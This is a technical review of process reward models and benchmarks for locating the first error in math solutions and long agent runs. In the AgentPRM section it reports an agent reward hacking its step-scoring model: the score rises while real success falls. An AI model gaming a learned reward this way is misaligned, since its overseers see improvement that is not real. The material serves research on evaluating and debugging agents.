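The team used eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions to school-level and competition problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mostly because this required no changes to standard language model training. The PRM then picked one of 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. With solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its choices were right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. With solutions from a DeepSeek model, its lead over the ORM was smaller, 47.0% to 45.3%.

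Labelling every step this way takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google, 2024) reduces the computation by using a binary search to find the first error. In one of its examples, a quarter of the rollouts from step 4 succeed, so the search moves to later steps. Half of the rollouts from step 6 succeed, but none from step 7 do, so step 7 is the first error. For a solution with M steps and *k* rollouts per step tested, the number of rollouts grows as *k* log M instead of *k*M.

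Their system, OmegaPRM, also saves the rollouts and searches the failed ones for further errors. It gives priority to failed rollouts that started from a prefix with a high success rate, because these contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. The team collected 1.5 million step labels this way and trained a PRM on them. Weighting votes among many solutions by the PRM's scores raised the success rate of Google's Gemini Pro on the 500 competition problems from 51% to 69.4%, although voting alone would probably account for part of that gain.

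### How rollout labels go wrong

Both kinds of label depend on what the model does after the step. In the roaming run, the agent's chance of success was 0.60 before the mistake at step 4 and 0.20 after it. The probability that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds from there is

1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83,

so the hard label would usually mark the mistake as right. With the prefix values from the earlier example, the first step marked wrong would most likely be step 5. It would be step 4 only 17% of the time.

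A weak agent causes the opposite error. Suppose the agent succeeds only 5% of the time on a hard task, even from a prefix without mistakes. All eight rollouts then fail with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66, in which case a correct step is labeled "wrong". Using 64 rollouts would reduce this probability to 4%, but it would also make it almost certain that at least one rollout recovers from a mistake like the one at step 4. More rollouts therefore can't fix both problems. Soft labels don't fix them either, because the wrong step in the first example would get about 0.20, which is higher than the roughly 0.05 for the correct step in the second.

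If every mistake had the 72% recovery rate of Rahman and colleagues' software runs, nearly all mistakes would get the hard label "right" after eight rollouts. At the 19% recovery rate of the terminal runs, 81% would. Recovery rates vary between mistakes, so the actual figures would be lower, but hard labels still seem poorly suited to finding errors in such runs.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels in mathematics with the human labels in PRM800K. Labels from the rollouts of a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters were 61.0% accurate. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family raised accuracy only to 63.1%, so a stronger model was not enough to fix the labels.

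The team made two corrections. First, a model judge checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revises the step being labelled. Any that do count as failures for that step. In the roaming example, a continuation in which the agent admits that line B was the wrong line would no longer count in favour of step 4. This correction raised the accuracy of the labels from 61.0% to 68.2%.

The second correction happens during training. The team trains a PRM on the corrected labels and then has it score the same steps. If a score differs from its label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label. The team then trains the PRM again.

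On ProcessBench, which tests finding the first error in mathematics solutions, the average F1 was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after both. All three PRMs were trained on the same 128,000 solutions. When choosing among eight solutions, the PRM trained on the original labels picked a correct answer 71.5% of the time, slightly less than the solver's 72.7% with a single attempt. The PRM trained on the corrected labels reached 75.9%, about the same as majority voting at 75.8%.

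The second correction is risky because it assumes the PRM is right whenever it strongly disagrees with a label. Xie and colleagues argue that this is usually true once the first correction has removed much of the noise. But if the PRM consistently misjudges one type of step, retraining it on its own scores would reinforce the mistake. The first correction could also miss an agent that switches to line A without mentioning that anything was wrong.

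### Why rollouts cost more for agents

A model can continue a partial mathematics solution at any time because the solution is only text. Continuing an agent's run also requires restoring the environment before each rollout, which Shen and colleagues managed for only 70 of 94 software runs. The agent then has to wait for its tools at every step of the rollout.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that rollouts are impossible when actions are irreversible. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where researchers cannot reset the world at will.

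Even where restoring is possible, applying Math-Shepherd's method to 440,000 agent runs of 30 steps each would require about 106 million restored environments.

### AgentPRM

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoids restoring intermediate states. The method, AgentPRM, runs an agent on the same task many times from the start and looks for runs that share the same history and next action. The target score for that action is the average result of those runs:

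Q̂(s, a) = (1 / |G(s, a)|) × Σ (discounted reward from that point on).

Here *s* is the full history so far, *a* is the next action and G(s, a) is the set of runs that contain both. With discounting, a later success can count for less than an earlier one.

Suppose ten roaming runs begin with the same three steps. In four of them, the agent then enables roaming on line B, and one of those runs still succeeds. In the other six, the agent chooses line A, and five succeed. Without discounting, the targets are 0.25 for line B and 0.83 for line A.

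This works well only when runs repeat each other exactly. If only one run passes through a step, the target is that run's discounted result, so a correct step in a failed run scores zero. Choudhury reports that far fewer states were visited more than once. Repeats would probably be even rarer in customer service, where the agent and the customer can word the same message in many ways.

AgentPRM trains the PRM and the agent together in a loop:

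1. Run the current agent many times and compute the targets.
2. Train the PRM to predict the targets.
3. Train the agent to choose actions that the PRM scores highly, while keeping it close to its previous version.
4. Repeat with the new agent.

The agent has to stay close to its previous version because the PRM was trained only on that version's runs, and its scores become less reliable as the agent's behaviour changes.

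Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent can take at most 30 actions. Both the agent and the PRM used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The table shows success rates on 134 games that differed from the training games. In the last column, the agent proposes 16 actions at each step and the PRM picks one, rather than choosing among 16 finished runs.

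| Training rounds | Agent alone | PRM picks each action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

With the same prompt but no training on the game, GPT-4o reached 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1%. The small agent trained with step scores did better than both of these much larger models. The PRM helped most in choosing actions after the first round. By the third round, its advantage was 2.9 percentage points, or four games.

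Choudhury also saw clear reward hacking. With a PRM trained on 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% after about 400 training steps and then fell to 70%, while its score from the PRM kept rising. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data to see whether they could detect the problem, but all their scores rose too.

If the result cannot be checked, a PRM can learn from demonstrations instead. Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, trains the PRM to distinguish an expert agent's steps from the learning agent's. With 10,000 expert runs, the learning agent reached a success rate of 82.8% after one round, compared with 73.9% for AgentPRM. The method requires an expert that already performs well, and the one in this experiment succeeded 91.0% of the time.

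These experiments show that scores derived from outcomes can improve an agent. Choudhury did not test whether a low score identifies the first mistake in a failed run.

### A run as a bag of prefixes

Jia and colleagues train the PRM directly on final outcomes, without rollouts. Under their prefix labels, a run is faulty if at least one of its prefixes is. This is a multiple-instance learning problem, in which the model must infer the labels of the items in a bag (the prefixes) from the label of the bag (the run).

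The PRM gives each prefix *t* a probability *p*ₜ of being faulty. A pooling rule combines these probabilities into one prediction for the run, and training compares that prediction with the actual outcome. The obvious rule is to take the maximum, since one faulty prefix makes the run faulty.

Max pooling failed in the team's early tests because it turned the PRM into an ORM. The last prefix contains the whole run, so the PRM can predict the result from that prefix alone. Only the prefix with the highest score affects the prediction, so the PRM can give every earlier prefix the same meaningless score without increasing the training loss.

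Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which higher-scoring prefixes count for more:

pooled score = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / Σ e^(pⱼ/α).

The temperature α controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Take a run with prefix scores p = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9) and α = 0.1. The last two prefixes have weights of about 0.27 and 0.73, and the first two have almost none, so the pooled score is

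0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.9 ≈ 0.87.

The maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.475. The main experiments used a temperature of 1.0, which gives a pooled score of 0.61.

The higher temperature makes it harder for the PRM to rely on the last prefix. Suppose it scores the first three prefixes of a failed four-step run 0 and the last one 1. At α = 1.0, the pooled score is 0.48, so training pushes the PRM to flag earlier prefixes as well. Flagging the last two raises the pooled score to 0.73. At α = 0.1, flagging only the last prefix already gives a pooled score above 0.999, almost the same as max pooling.

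A PRM could also get a high pooled score by flagging every prefix, but any flag in a successful run counts as an error, which discourages this. The temperature has to balance these two pressures. Jia and colleagues proved that, at a low enough temperature, the correct prefix labels are essentially the only optimal solution. In practice, a very low temperature concentrates training on one prefix and gives the other faulty prefixes too little signal.

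The proof assumes that a run succeeds only if it contains no errors, and that error-free prefixes appear often enough in successful runs relative to failed ones. A software agent can break the first assumption by making a mistake and then repairing it, which produces a successful run with faulty prefixes. The second assumption fails when an agent never completes a hard task, because all of its error-free prefixes then come from failed runs.

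The team tested the method only on mathematics. On ProcessBench, its average F1 was 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter base model and 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The next-best methods trained from outcomes scored 30.9 and 38.1, so the lead with the larger model was small, at 2.1 points. When the team trained PRMs with the labelling methods of Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, the larger model scored 27.8 and 30.8. The new method therefore found errors better than these two, without the extra computation of rollouts. The team chose the temperature using step labels from one of the four ProcessBench problem sets, so the method did use some step labels.

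### Few step labels, or none at all

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without step labels or final answers. They insert a plus sign after each step of a solution before a possible first error and a minus sign after the error itself. A language model gives the probability of each sign, and the product of these probabilities is a score for how plausible that location is. The PRM learns to choose locations with high scores.

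The method scores several solutions together so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples. This created a loophole in which the joint score could become very high if every solution had its error at the same step, so the team had to add a correction.

The resulting PRM beat the same language model scoring solutions one at a time, with an F1 of 58.3 versus 49.8 on the easiest ProcessBench problems and 39.8 versus 26.6 on the hardest. When choosing among eight solutions, it did as well as a PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on human labels (60.1% versus 60.0%), but they acknowledge that it may still locate errors less well than the best PRMs trained on step labels. Equal performance at choosing solutions is therefore weak evidence that two PRMs are equally good at finding errors.

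Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine a small number of step labels with many final results. Their PRM estimates two probabilities at each step. The break probability *b*ₜ is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid work, and the repair probability *r*ₜ is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. The probability that the work is valid after step *t* is

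vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)rₜ.

Suppose the work is valid with probability 0.95 before a step with a break probability of 0.8 and no chance of repair. The probability that the work is valid falls to 0.19. If the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, it rises to 0.91. Step labels train these values directly, while the final result trains the last value directly and the earlier ones through the formula. If the answer is right despite an early mistake, a later step probably repaired it.

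Allowing for repairs seems better suited to agents than a rule under which a faulty prefix stays faulty, but Gan and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. Removing repairs lowered the ProcessBench F1 by only 1.3 points. In the trained model, the probability after a typical step depended only weakly on the probability before it, with a median coefficient of 0.09. The PRM therefore scored each prefix mostly independently of the previous probability, and the formula contributed less than its design suggests.

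### Learning to check steps by judging the result

In Gan and colleagues' own comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a PRM with large-scale step supervision, still led on ProcessBench. Its step labels came from rollouts and a model judge, so its lead doesn't show that human labels are necessary. TIPS, a method published in the same month, has since overtaken it using only final outcomes.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes TIPS, in which a language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then judges the final result. Training rewards only the final judgment. The idea is that reasoning that catches a wrong step is more likely to lead to a correct judgment, so rewarding the judgment also improves the step labels.

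The table compares average F1 on ProcessBench. The base models differ, so only large gaps are informative.

| PRM | Main training labels | Base model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Final answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.2 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | None | Qwen2.5-14B | 48.4 |
| Gan and colleagues, outcomes only | Filtered final answers | Qwen3-4B | 56.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | Corrected rollout labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.4 |
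| Gan and colleagues, both kinds | Final answers and 20% of PRM800K | Qwen3-4B | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Large-scale step labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.5 |
| TIPS | 3,200 final results | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.2 |

TIPS also beat the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which scored 78.3. Part of TIPS's advantage comes from its newer base model, which reasons at length, but that model scored only 60.3 before training. With another version of the same base model, TIPS scored 77.7, while a PRM trained on rollout labels scored 61.7.

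The first pass through the training data raised the model's F1 by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them immediately. The drawback is that the model writes about 1,800 tokens per solution, while a PRM that outputs numbers can score all the steps in one pass.

TIPS can fail in a similar way to max pooling. With an older base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the verdicts on final results kept improving while the F1 for locating errors peaked early and then fell. The model had apparently learned to recognise bad solutions without finding the mistake.

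TIPS is also the only method in the table with results on agent runs, and its gains there are much smaller. On AgentProcessBench, it raised first-error accuracy from 43.7% to 49.1% with the model that scored 85.2 in mathematics. With two other models, it raised accuracy by 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. On the benchmark's τ²-Bench runs, which include customer service tasks like the roaming example, the best result was 50.4%.

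The paper attributes this to an agent's result depending less directly on its individual steps. A run can fail without any clearly wrong step, because the agent never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored without making progress. Agents can also recover from mistakes, which further weakens the connection between steps and results. At the 72% recovery rate in Rahman and colleagues' software runs, knowing only that the agent made a mistake leaves about 0.86 bits of uncertainty about whether it succeeded, out of a maximum of 1. A model can therefore get better at finding mistakes in such runs without predicting their results much more accurately, so training on results provides only a weak signal for improving the step labels.

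## How accurately the first error is found in long runs

TIPS, trained on final results, reached a first-error accuracy of 49.1% on AgentProcessBench. Some general-purpose models score higher on it with only a prompt. But most of the benchmark's runs are short, and accuracy falls as runs get longer.

### AgentProcessBench

Fan and colleagues had 20 models label every step of the benchmark's 1,000 runs. The runs are split equally among HotpotQA (questions that take several Wikipedia lookups), GAIA (web research), BFCL (calls to software functions) and τ²-Bench. They contain 8,509 steps in total, or about 8.5 per run. Failed τ²-Bench runs are the longest group, averaging 15.8 steps.

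The results below are averages over the four sources. A "thinking" model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The best model labels more than four in five steps correctly, but in about a third of runs it puts the first error in the wrong place, misses it or reports one that isn't there.

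Step accuracy looks less impressive next to a simple baseline. Based on the benchmark's label counts, a model that marked every step +1 would average roughly 58%, more than Llama 3.3 70B does. On BFCL, where most steps are correct, it would score about 77%, and only three of the 20 models score higher.

Fan and colleagues found that the best closed model and the best open one both gave the +1 label too often. The models overlooked small factual errors and broken rules in long messages, failed actions that the agent repeated unchanged, and tool calls that were slightly wrong. In the roaming run, a model with this bias might accept step 4 because the tool reported success, and notice a problem only when the customer complains at step 9. The models also sometimes flagged a good step for breaking a rule that did not exist.

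Both models had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. This mistake lowers step accuracy but doesn't change the predicted first error.

On the longest quarter of runs from each source, step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Length is probably not the only cause. In three of the four sources, failed runs are longer than successful ones, so the longest quarter contains fewer runs in which "no error" is the right answer.

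### Judging a single action

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge a single action without having to search for the error. Each of the 984 cases contains the run so far, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The model has to pick the correct action, so guessing would score 50%.

The wrong actions come from two procedures. In one, a model proposes the next action at some point in a known correct run, and the team keeps the proposal if it differs in substance from the correct action. In the other, an agent completes a run and fails, and a language model picks out the first wrong step and writes a correction. Three models checked the resulting pairs of wrong and correct actions, and people reviewed some of the cases where the models disagreed.

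Li and colleagues tested 17 models, including three versions of ToolPRM, a 4-billion-parameter PRM they trained for tool use. The table includes the best version.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM, trained with reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
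| Math-Shepherd | 59.3% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
| Web-Shepherd | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |

PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing did no better than guessing, so skill at judging steps in those domains does not automatically transfer to tool use. ToolPRM had the highest average, but it was trained on data from BFCL and ToolSandbox. Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 both did better than ToolPRM on GTA and ToolTalk, which it was not trained on.

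GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, both general-purpose models, scored below 50% on BFCL, which is surprising because both had helped check the labels. In one case, the user wants to copy some files into a folder. The copy tool works only within the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. The wrong action matches the user's request but breaks the tool's rule. Cases like this may explain the low scores, though label errors could also contribute. People agreed with 96 of the 100 labels they checked, but that sample covered the whole benchmark, not just BFCL.

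Even a high score on this test would not guarantee that the model can find errors accurately in a real run. The test gives the model two actions to compare, one of which is always wrong. In a real run, the model has to judge a single action at each step, and most of those actions are fine.

### Why length makes the task harder

Suppose a checker reads a run from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers wrong. It wrongly flags each good step with probability *q* and catches a real error with probability *d*. To find a first error at step *k*, it has to pass all *k* − 1 good steps before it and then flag step *k*:

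P(found) = (1 − q)^(k − 1) × d.

A checker that wrongly flags 5% of good steps and catches 80% of real errors would get these results:

| Position of the first error | Chance of no earlier false alarm | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 81% | 65% |
| Step 10 | 63% | 50% |
| Step 30 | 23% | 18% |
| Step 100 | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The checker recognises the error equally well in every row, but it finds the error less often in the later rows because it has more chances to raise a false alarm first. To find an error at step 30 as often as one at step 5, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.7%.

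A stricter threshold can therefore help in long runs even if the checker misses more errors. If the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 50%, the chance of finding a first error at step 5 falls from 65% to 48%, but at step 30 it rises from 18% to 37%. A threshold that works well on ten-step runs may work poorly on 100-step runs.

This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice, they probably cluster in runs whose tasks the checker handles badly, while other runs have none. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10% in half of the runs and zero in the other half. The average is still 5%, but the checker now finds an error at step 30 in 42% of runs instead of 18%. Assuming independence therefore tends to exaggerate how much accuracy falls as runs get longer.

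Real errors are not independent either. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, about 40% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong. When a checker misses the first error, the next step is therefore often wrong too, so in many cases the checker may flag an error only a step or two late.

The formula also doesn't apply directly to a judge that reads the whole run before answering. Such a judge can use the complaint at step 9 of the roaming run to reconsider step 4, and it can compare several suspicious steps. A longer run still gives it more steps that it could pick by mistake.

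### Who&When in 2025 and 2026

The "hand-crafted" runs in Who&When come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by people. The shorter, "algorithm-generated" runs have at most ten steps and come from teams assembled by a program.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the dataset in 2025, using GPT-4o as their main judge. When GPT-4o did not have the correct answer to the agents' task, its best step accuracy was 8.77% on the hand-crafted runs, compared with 4.2% for random guessing, and 16.6% on the short runs, below the 19.1% for random guessing.

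Zhang and colleagues also divided the hand-crafted runs into five groups by length. In the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero for all three ways of presenting the run to the judge. Among the reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 reached only 13.8% on the hand-crafted runs, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 6.9%.

Newer models are much better at finding the first error. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on short runs, which average 9 steps, and on hand-crafted runs, which average 29.

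| Model | Short runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

These test sets are small. The percentages are consistent with 63 short runs and 28 hand-crafted ones. If those counts are right, Opus 4.8 found the decisive step in 11 hand-crafted runs and Opus 5 in 10, which is too small a difference to show which model is better. The true accuracy of Opus 4.8 on such runs could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. The improvement since 2025 is large enough to be real, but the ranking of the current models is not reliable.

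### What the judge can see

Who&When is difficult partly because its records are incomplete. They contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received, such as its instructions and the earlier messages it could see. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from these records.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs with complete records: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from Captain-Agent (a system that assembles a new team for each task) and 44 from SWE-agent, which repairs software. Annotators labelled the step at which failure became inevitable, and GPT-4o was the main judge.

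GPT-4o found the labelled step in 30% of runs when it had access to the complete record and the correct answer or test results. When Chen and colleagues hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 17%. Hiding only the answer or test results lowered it much less, to 26.1%. When debugging an agent, keeping full records may therefore help more than knowing the correct answer.

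In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy also depended on where in the run the labelled step was. GPT-4o found 8% of the labelled steps in the first third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. A bad plan at the start may cause no visible trouble for many steps, while a late failure often comes with a clear contradiction or an error message. The other two systems did not show this pattern.

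Low accuracy on early errors matters less for retries than it might seem. If the mistake is at step 5, restarting from the beginning loses only four good steps. It is worse if the judge picks a late step, because retrying from there would keep the early mistake.

### Runs of 30 to 300 steps

Rahman and colleagues turned part of their collection into TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. It includes runs without mistakes, and annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run. Runs average about 31 steps, close to the average for the hand-crafted runs in Who&When.

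The team tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best accuracy in finding the first error was 26.8% on failed software runs and 32.3% on failed terminal runs. Accuracy fell further as the runs got longer. The open-weight models did about as well as the proprietary ones. All six also had trouble deciding whether a run had failed. Some flagged too many good runs, while others missed real failures.

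*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains much longer runs. Its 1,140 failed runs average 156 steps and come from five sources, including software repair, web browsing and travel planning. The task is to find the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired. In half of the runs, at least 48 more steps follow that error, and in 28.4% more than 100 do.

In one travel-planning run, an agent began recording nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights at step 73. A later check corrected a mistake in the food and activity budget but not the hotel total. Like the wrong line in the roaming run, the wrong price passed through several reasonable-looking steps without causing an error message.

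With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, five existing methods found the error's exact step in 2.8% to 13.2% of the long runs. The same methods and model reached 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When. The team's own method, RCTA, raised accuracy on the long runs to 24.1%.

Success on shorter runs was a poor predictor of these results. The best version of the method in *FALAT* (2026) reached 46.0% on the short Who&When runs and 29.1% on the hand-crafted ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. On LongRCA Bench, where it used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same method came last with 2.8%.

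GPT-5.6 Sol has results at three run lengths. The LongRCA figure comes from a sample of 200 runs, with equal numbers from each source. The random-guess figure for LongRCA is a rough estimate based on the average run length.

| Runs | Average length | GPT-5.6 Sol | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 9 steps | 50.8% | 19% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 29 steps | 25.0% | 4% |
| LongRCA Bench, sample | About 160 steps | 17.0% | About 1% |

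Accuracy falls by two thirds from the first row to the last, but the number of possible answers grows about 18-fold. In long runs, the model seldom identifies the exact step, but it still narrows down the error's location considerably. The tasks, prompts and records also differ between the rows, so length cannot explain the whole decline.

Results within LongRCA Bench suggest that length has a limited effect once runs are long. All six methods did best on the shortest group of runs, but accuracy did not fall steadily after that. RCTA's accuracy rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest. This is very different from the independent false-alarm model, in which a checker almost never finds an error that follows 100 good steps.

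Accuracy also depends on the type of task. The software runs average 287 steps, and a judge that read each run in a single pass found the error in 1.6% of them. RCTA found it in 38.3%, its best result on any source, partly because it compares a suspicious action with the instruction that led to it.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also reports large differences between tasks. Its method had the best average over seven datasets, at 34.11%. A version without one of its components found the critical step in 46.25% of τ²-Bench runs but only 16.28% of runs from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks. A competing method found it in 2.32% of the SWE-bench Pro runs.

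Exact accuracy may be too strict a measure for retries, since going back a few steps too far repeats little work. On LongRCA Bench, RCTA came within five steps of the labelled error in 37.4% of runs. A system that always restarted five steps before RCTA's answer would start at or before the error in at least that share of runs. In those cases it would repeat at most ten good steps, a small part of a 156-step run.

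### How far the labels can be trusted

People also struggle to find the error in very long runs. In LongRCA Bench, 294 runs had labels from more than one annotator. Pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts reviewed the disagreements before the team finalized the labels.

This 40.3% agreement rate roughly indicates how well a person would score. If all annotators were equally reliable and no two made the same mistake, each would have to be right about 63% of the time to produce it. The best automatic result, 24.1%, is far below that, so the models still have room to improve. But a judge that scored 70% might be as good as a single trained annotator, and the 30% it got wrong could include many debatable labels.

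Annotators agreed more on the shorter runs in TRAVERSE, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for the location of the first mistake. In TraceElephant, agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 by Krippendorff's alpha, which uses a similar scale. Less reliable labels in longer runs may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of length on the models.

The idea of a "first" error also becomes less clear when an agent calls several tools at once. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for this situation, represents a run as a graph of which calls depend on the results of others. Its 14 types of error include mistakes about these dependencies and about which calls can run at the same time. If an agent enables roaming on the wrong line while it checks the data allowance, neither call comes first. A judge would have to look for the earliest faulty call in the chain that led to the failure, and the order of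 the calls in the log might be misleading.

Finally, a high score can result from first errors tending to occur at the same position. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI systems doing scientific work, the first error occurred at the first tool call in 68.1% of 116 faulty runs. Always picking that call would therefore be right that often without reading the runs, while a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. This would not work on TRAVERSE, where first errors are spread over many positions.

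## Methods that locate errors better

How accurately a judge finds the first error depends on its language model, how it reads the run, and what it can check.

### Reading order

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of showing GPT-4o the failed runs in Who&When:

- **All-at-once:** the model receives the whole run and names the decisive step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model receives the run one step at a time and judges whether the newest step contains a mistake. The search stops at the first "yes".
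- **Binary search:** the model reads the whole run and chooses the half that contains the mistake. It then reads only that half, and continues until one step remains.

Unlike OmegaPRM's, this binary search runs no rollouts.

The team also built a hybrid that uses all-at-once to name the responsible agent, since that method was the best at it, and then goes step by step through that agent's steps only. The table shows results on the hand-crafted runs, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the agents' task.

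| Strategy | Tokens per run | Right agent | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% | 43.1% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% | 36.2% |
| Step-by-step | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% | 33.6% |
| Hybrid | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% | – |

The methods process different amounts of text because some reread the run more than others. Binary search reads the whole run, then half of it, then a quarter, for a total of about twice the run's length. Step-by-step resends all the earlier steps each time. For 30 steps of equal length, checking every step would mean reading 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 step-lengths of text instead of 30. In measurements, step-by-step processed only about five times as much text as all-at-once, because the search usually stops early. The hybrid processed more than all-at-once and step-by-step combined, probably because it skips the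 other agents' steps and so avoids many false alarms that would have ended the search.

The hybrid is nearly three times as accurate as all-at-once but uses almost nine times as many tokens. There are only 58 hand-crafted runs, so the hybrid's lead over step-by-step is two or three runs.

Step-by-step was more accurate than all-at-once when the answer had to be exact or within one step. All-at-once was more accurate with a tolerance of two steps, and with three steps it led by 30.2% to 18.1%. A single early false alarm ends a step-by-step search, possibly far from the real error, while a model that has seen the whole run can at least pick the right region. Still, the 43.1% is not far above chance. In a run of 29 steps, a random guess would land within five steps of a randomly placed error about 34% of the time.

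The best reading order also depends on the model. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, repeated two of the strategies with GPT-5.1. When the model wasn't given the correct answer, step-by-step found the exact step in 24.1% of the hand-crafted runs, and all-at-once in 3.4%. Counting answers within three steps as correct, the rates were 44.8% and 29.3%. On the short runs, all-at-once still did better at that tolerance. GPT-5.1 apparently raises fewer early false alarms than GPT-4o, which would make reading in order more useful.

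### Checking what the agent claims

An agent often goes wrong by treating a guess as a fact and building on it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIFT, a method for tracing such guesses, and TELBench, a benchmark to test it.

The benchmark comes from 2,790 runs by research agents, which search the web and combine what they find into an answer. Three models each attempted 465 tasks, once with each of two agent frameworks. The team divided every run into spans, stretches of work with one local goal, such as checking a source. Two language models flagged spans as possibly faulty, and human experts checked those flags against the run.

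A span is faulty only if the agent commits to a mistaken or unsupported claim, or builds on one, in a way that affects its answer. A failed search or a tentative idea does not count as an error. By this standard, 2.9% of the search spans and 60.5% of the spans in which the agent made a decision were faulty. Errors also occurred in 36.9% of the successful runs. From the 1,890 runs with at least one error, the team selected 1,000 in which the record itself contains the evidence of the mistake. These runs average about 12 spans.

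DRIFT examines a run in four stages:

1. A model lists the agent's important claims. For each claim, it records where the claim first appears, where the agent starts to rely on it and which later spans reuse it.
2. A second prompt looks for evidence in the run and rates the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. Specialised prompts recheck the doubtful claims, for example those about a person's identity or a calculation.
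4. A final prompt marks the spans in which the agent commits to an unsupported claim or reuses it. If the agent dropped the claim without relying on it, the span is not an error.

In the roaming run, the list would include the claim that the customer is using line B. The agent first relies on this claim at step 4, but the phone number from step 1 contradicts it. DRIFT could therefore flag step 4 without waiting for the complaint at step 9.

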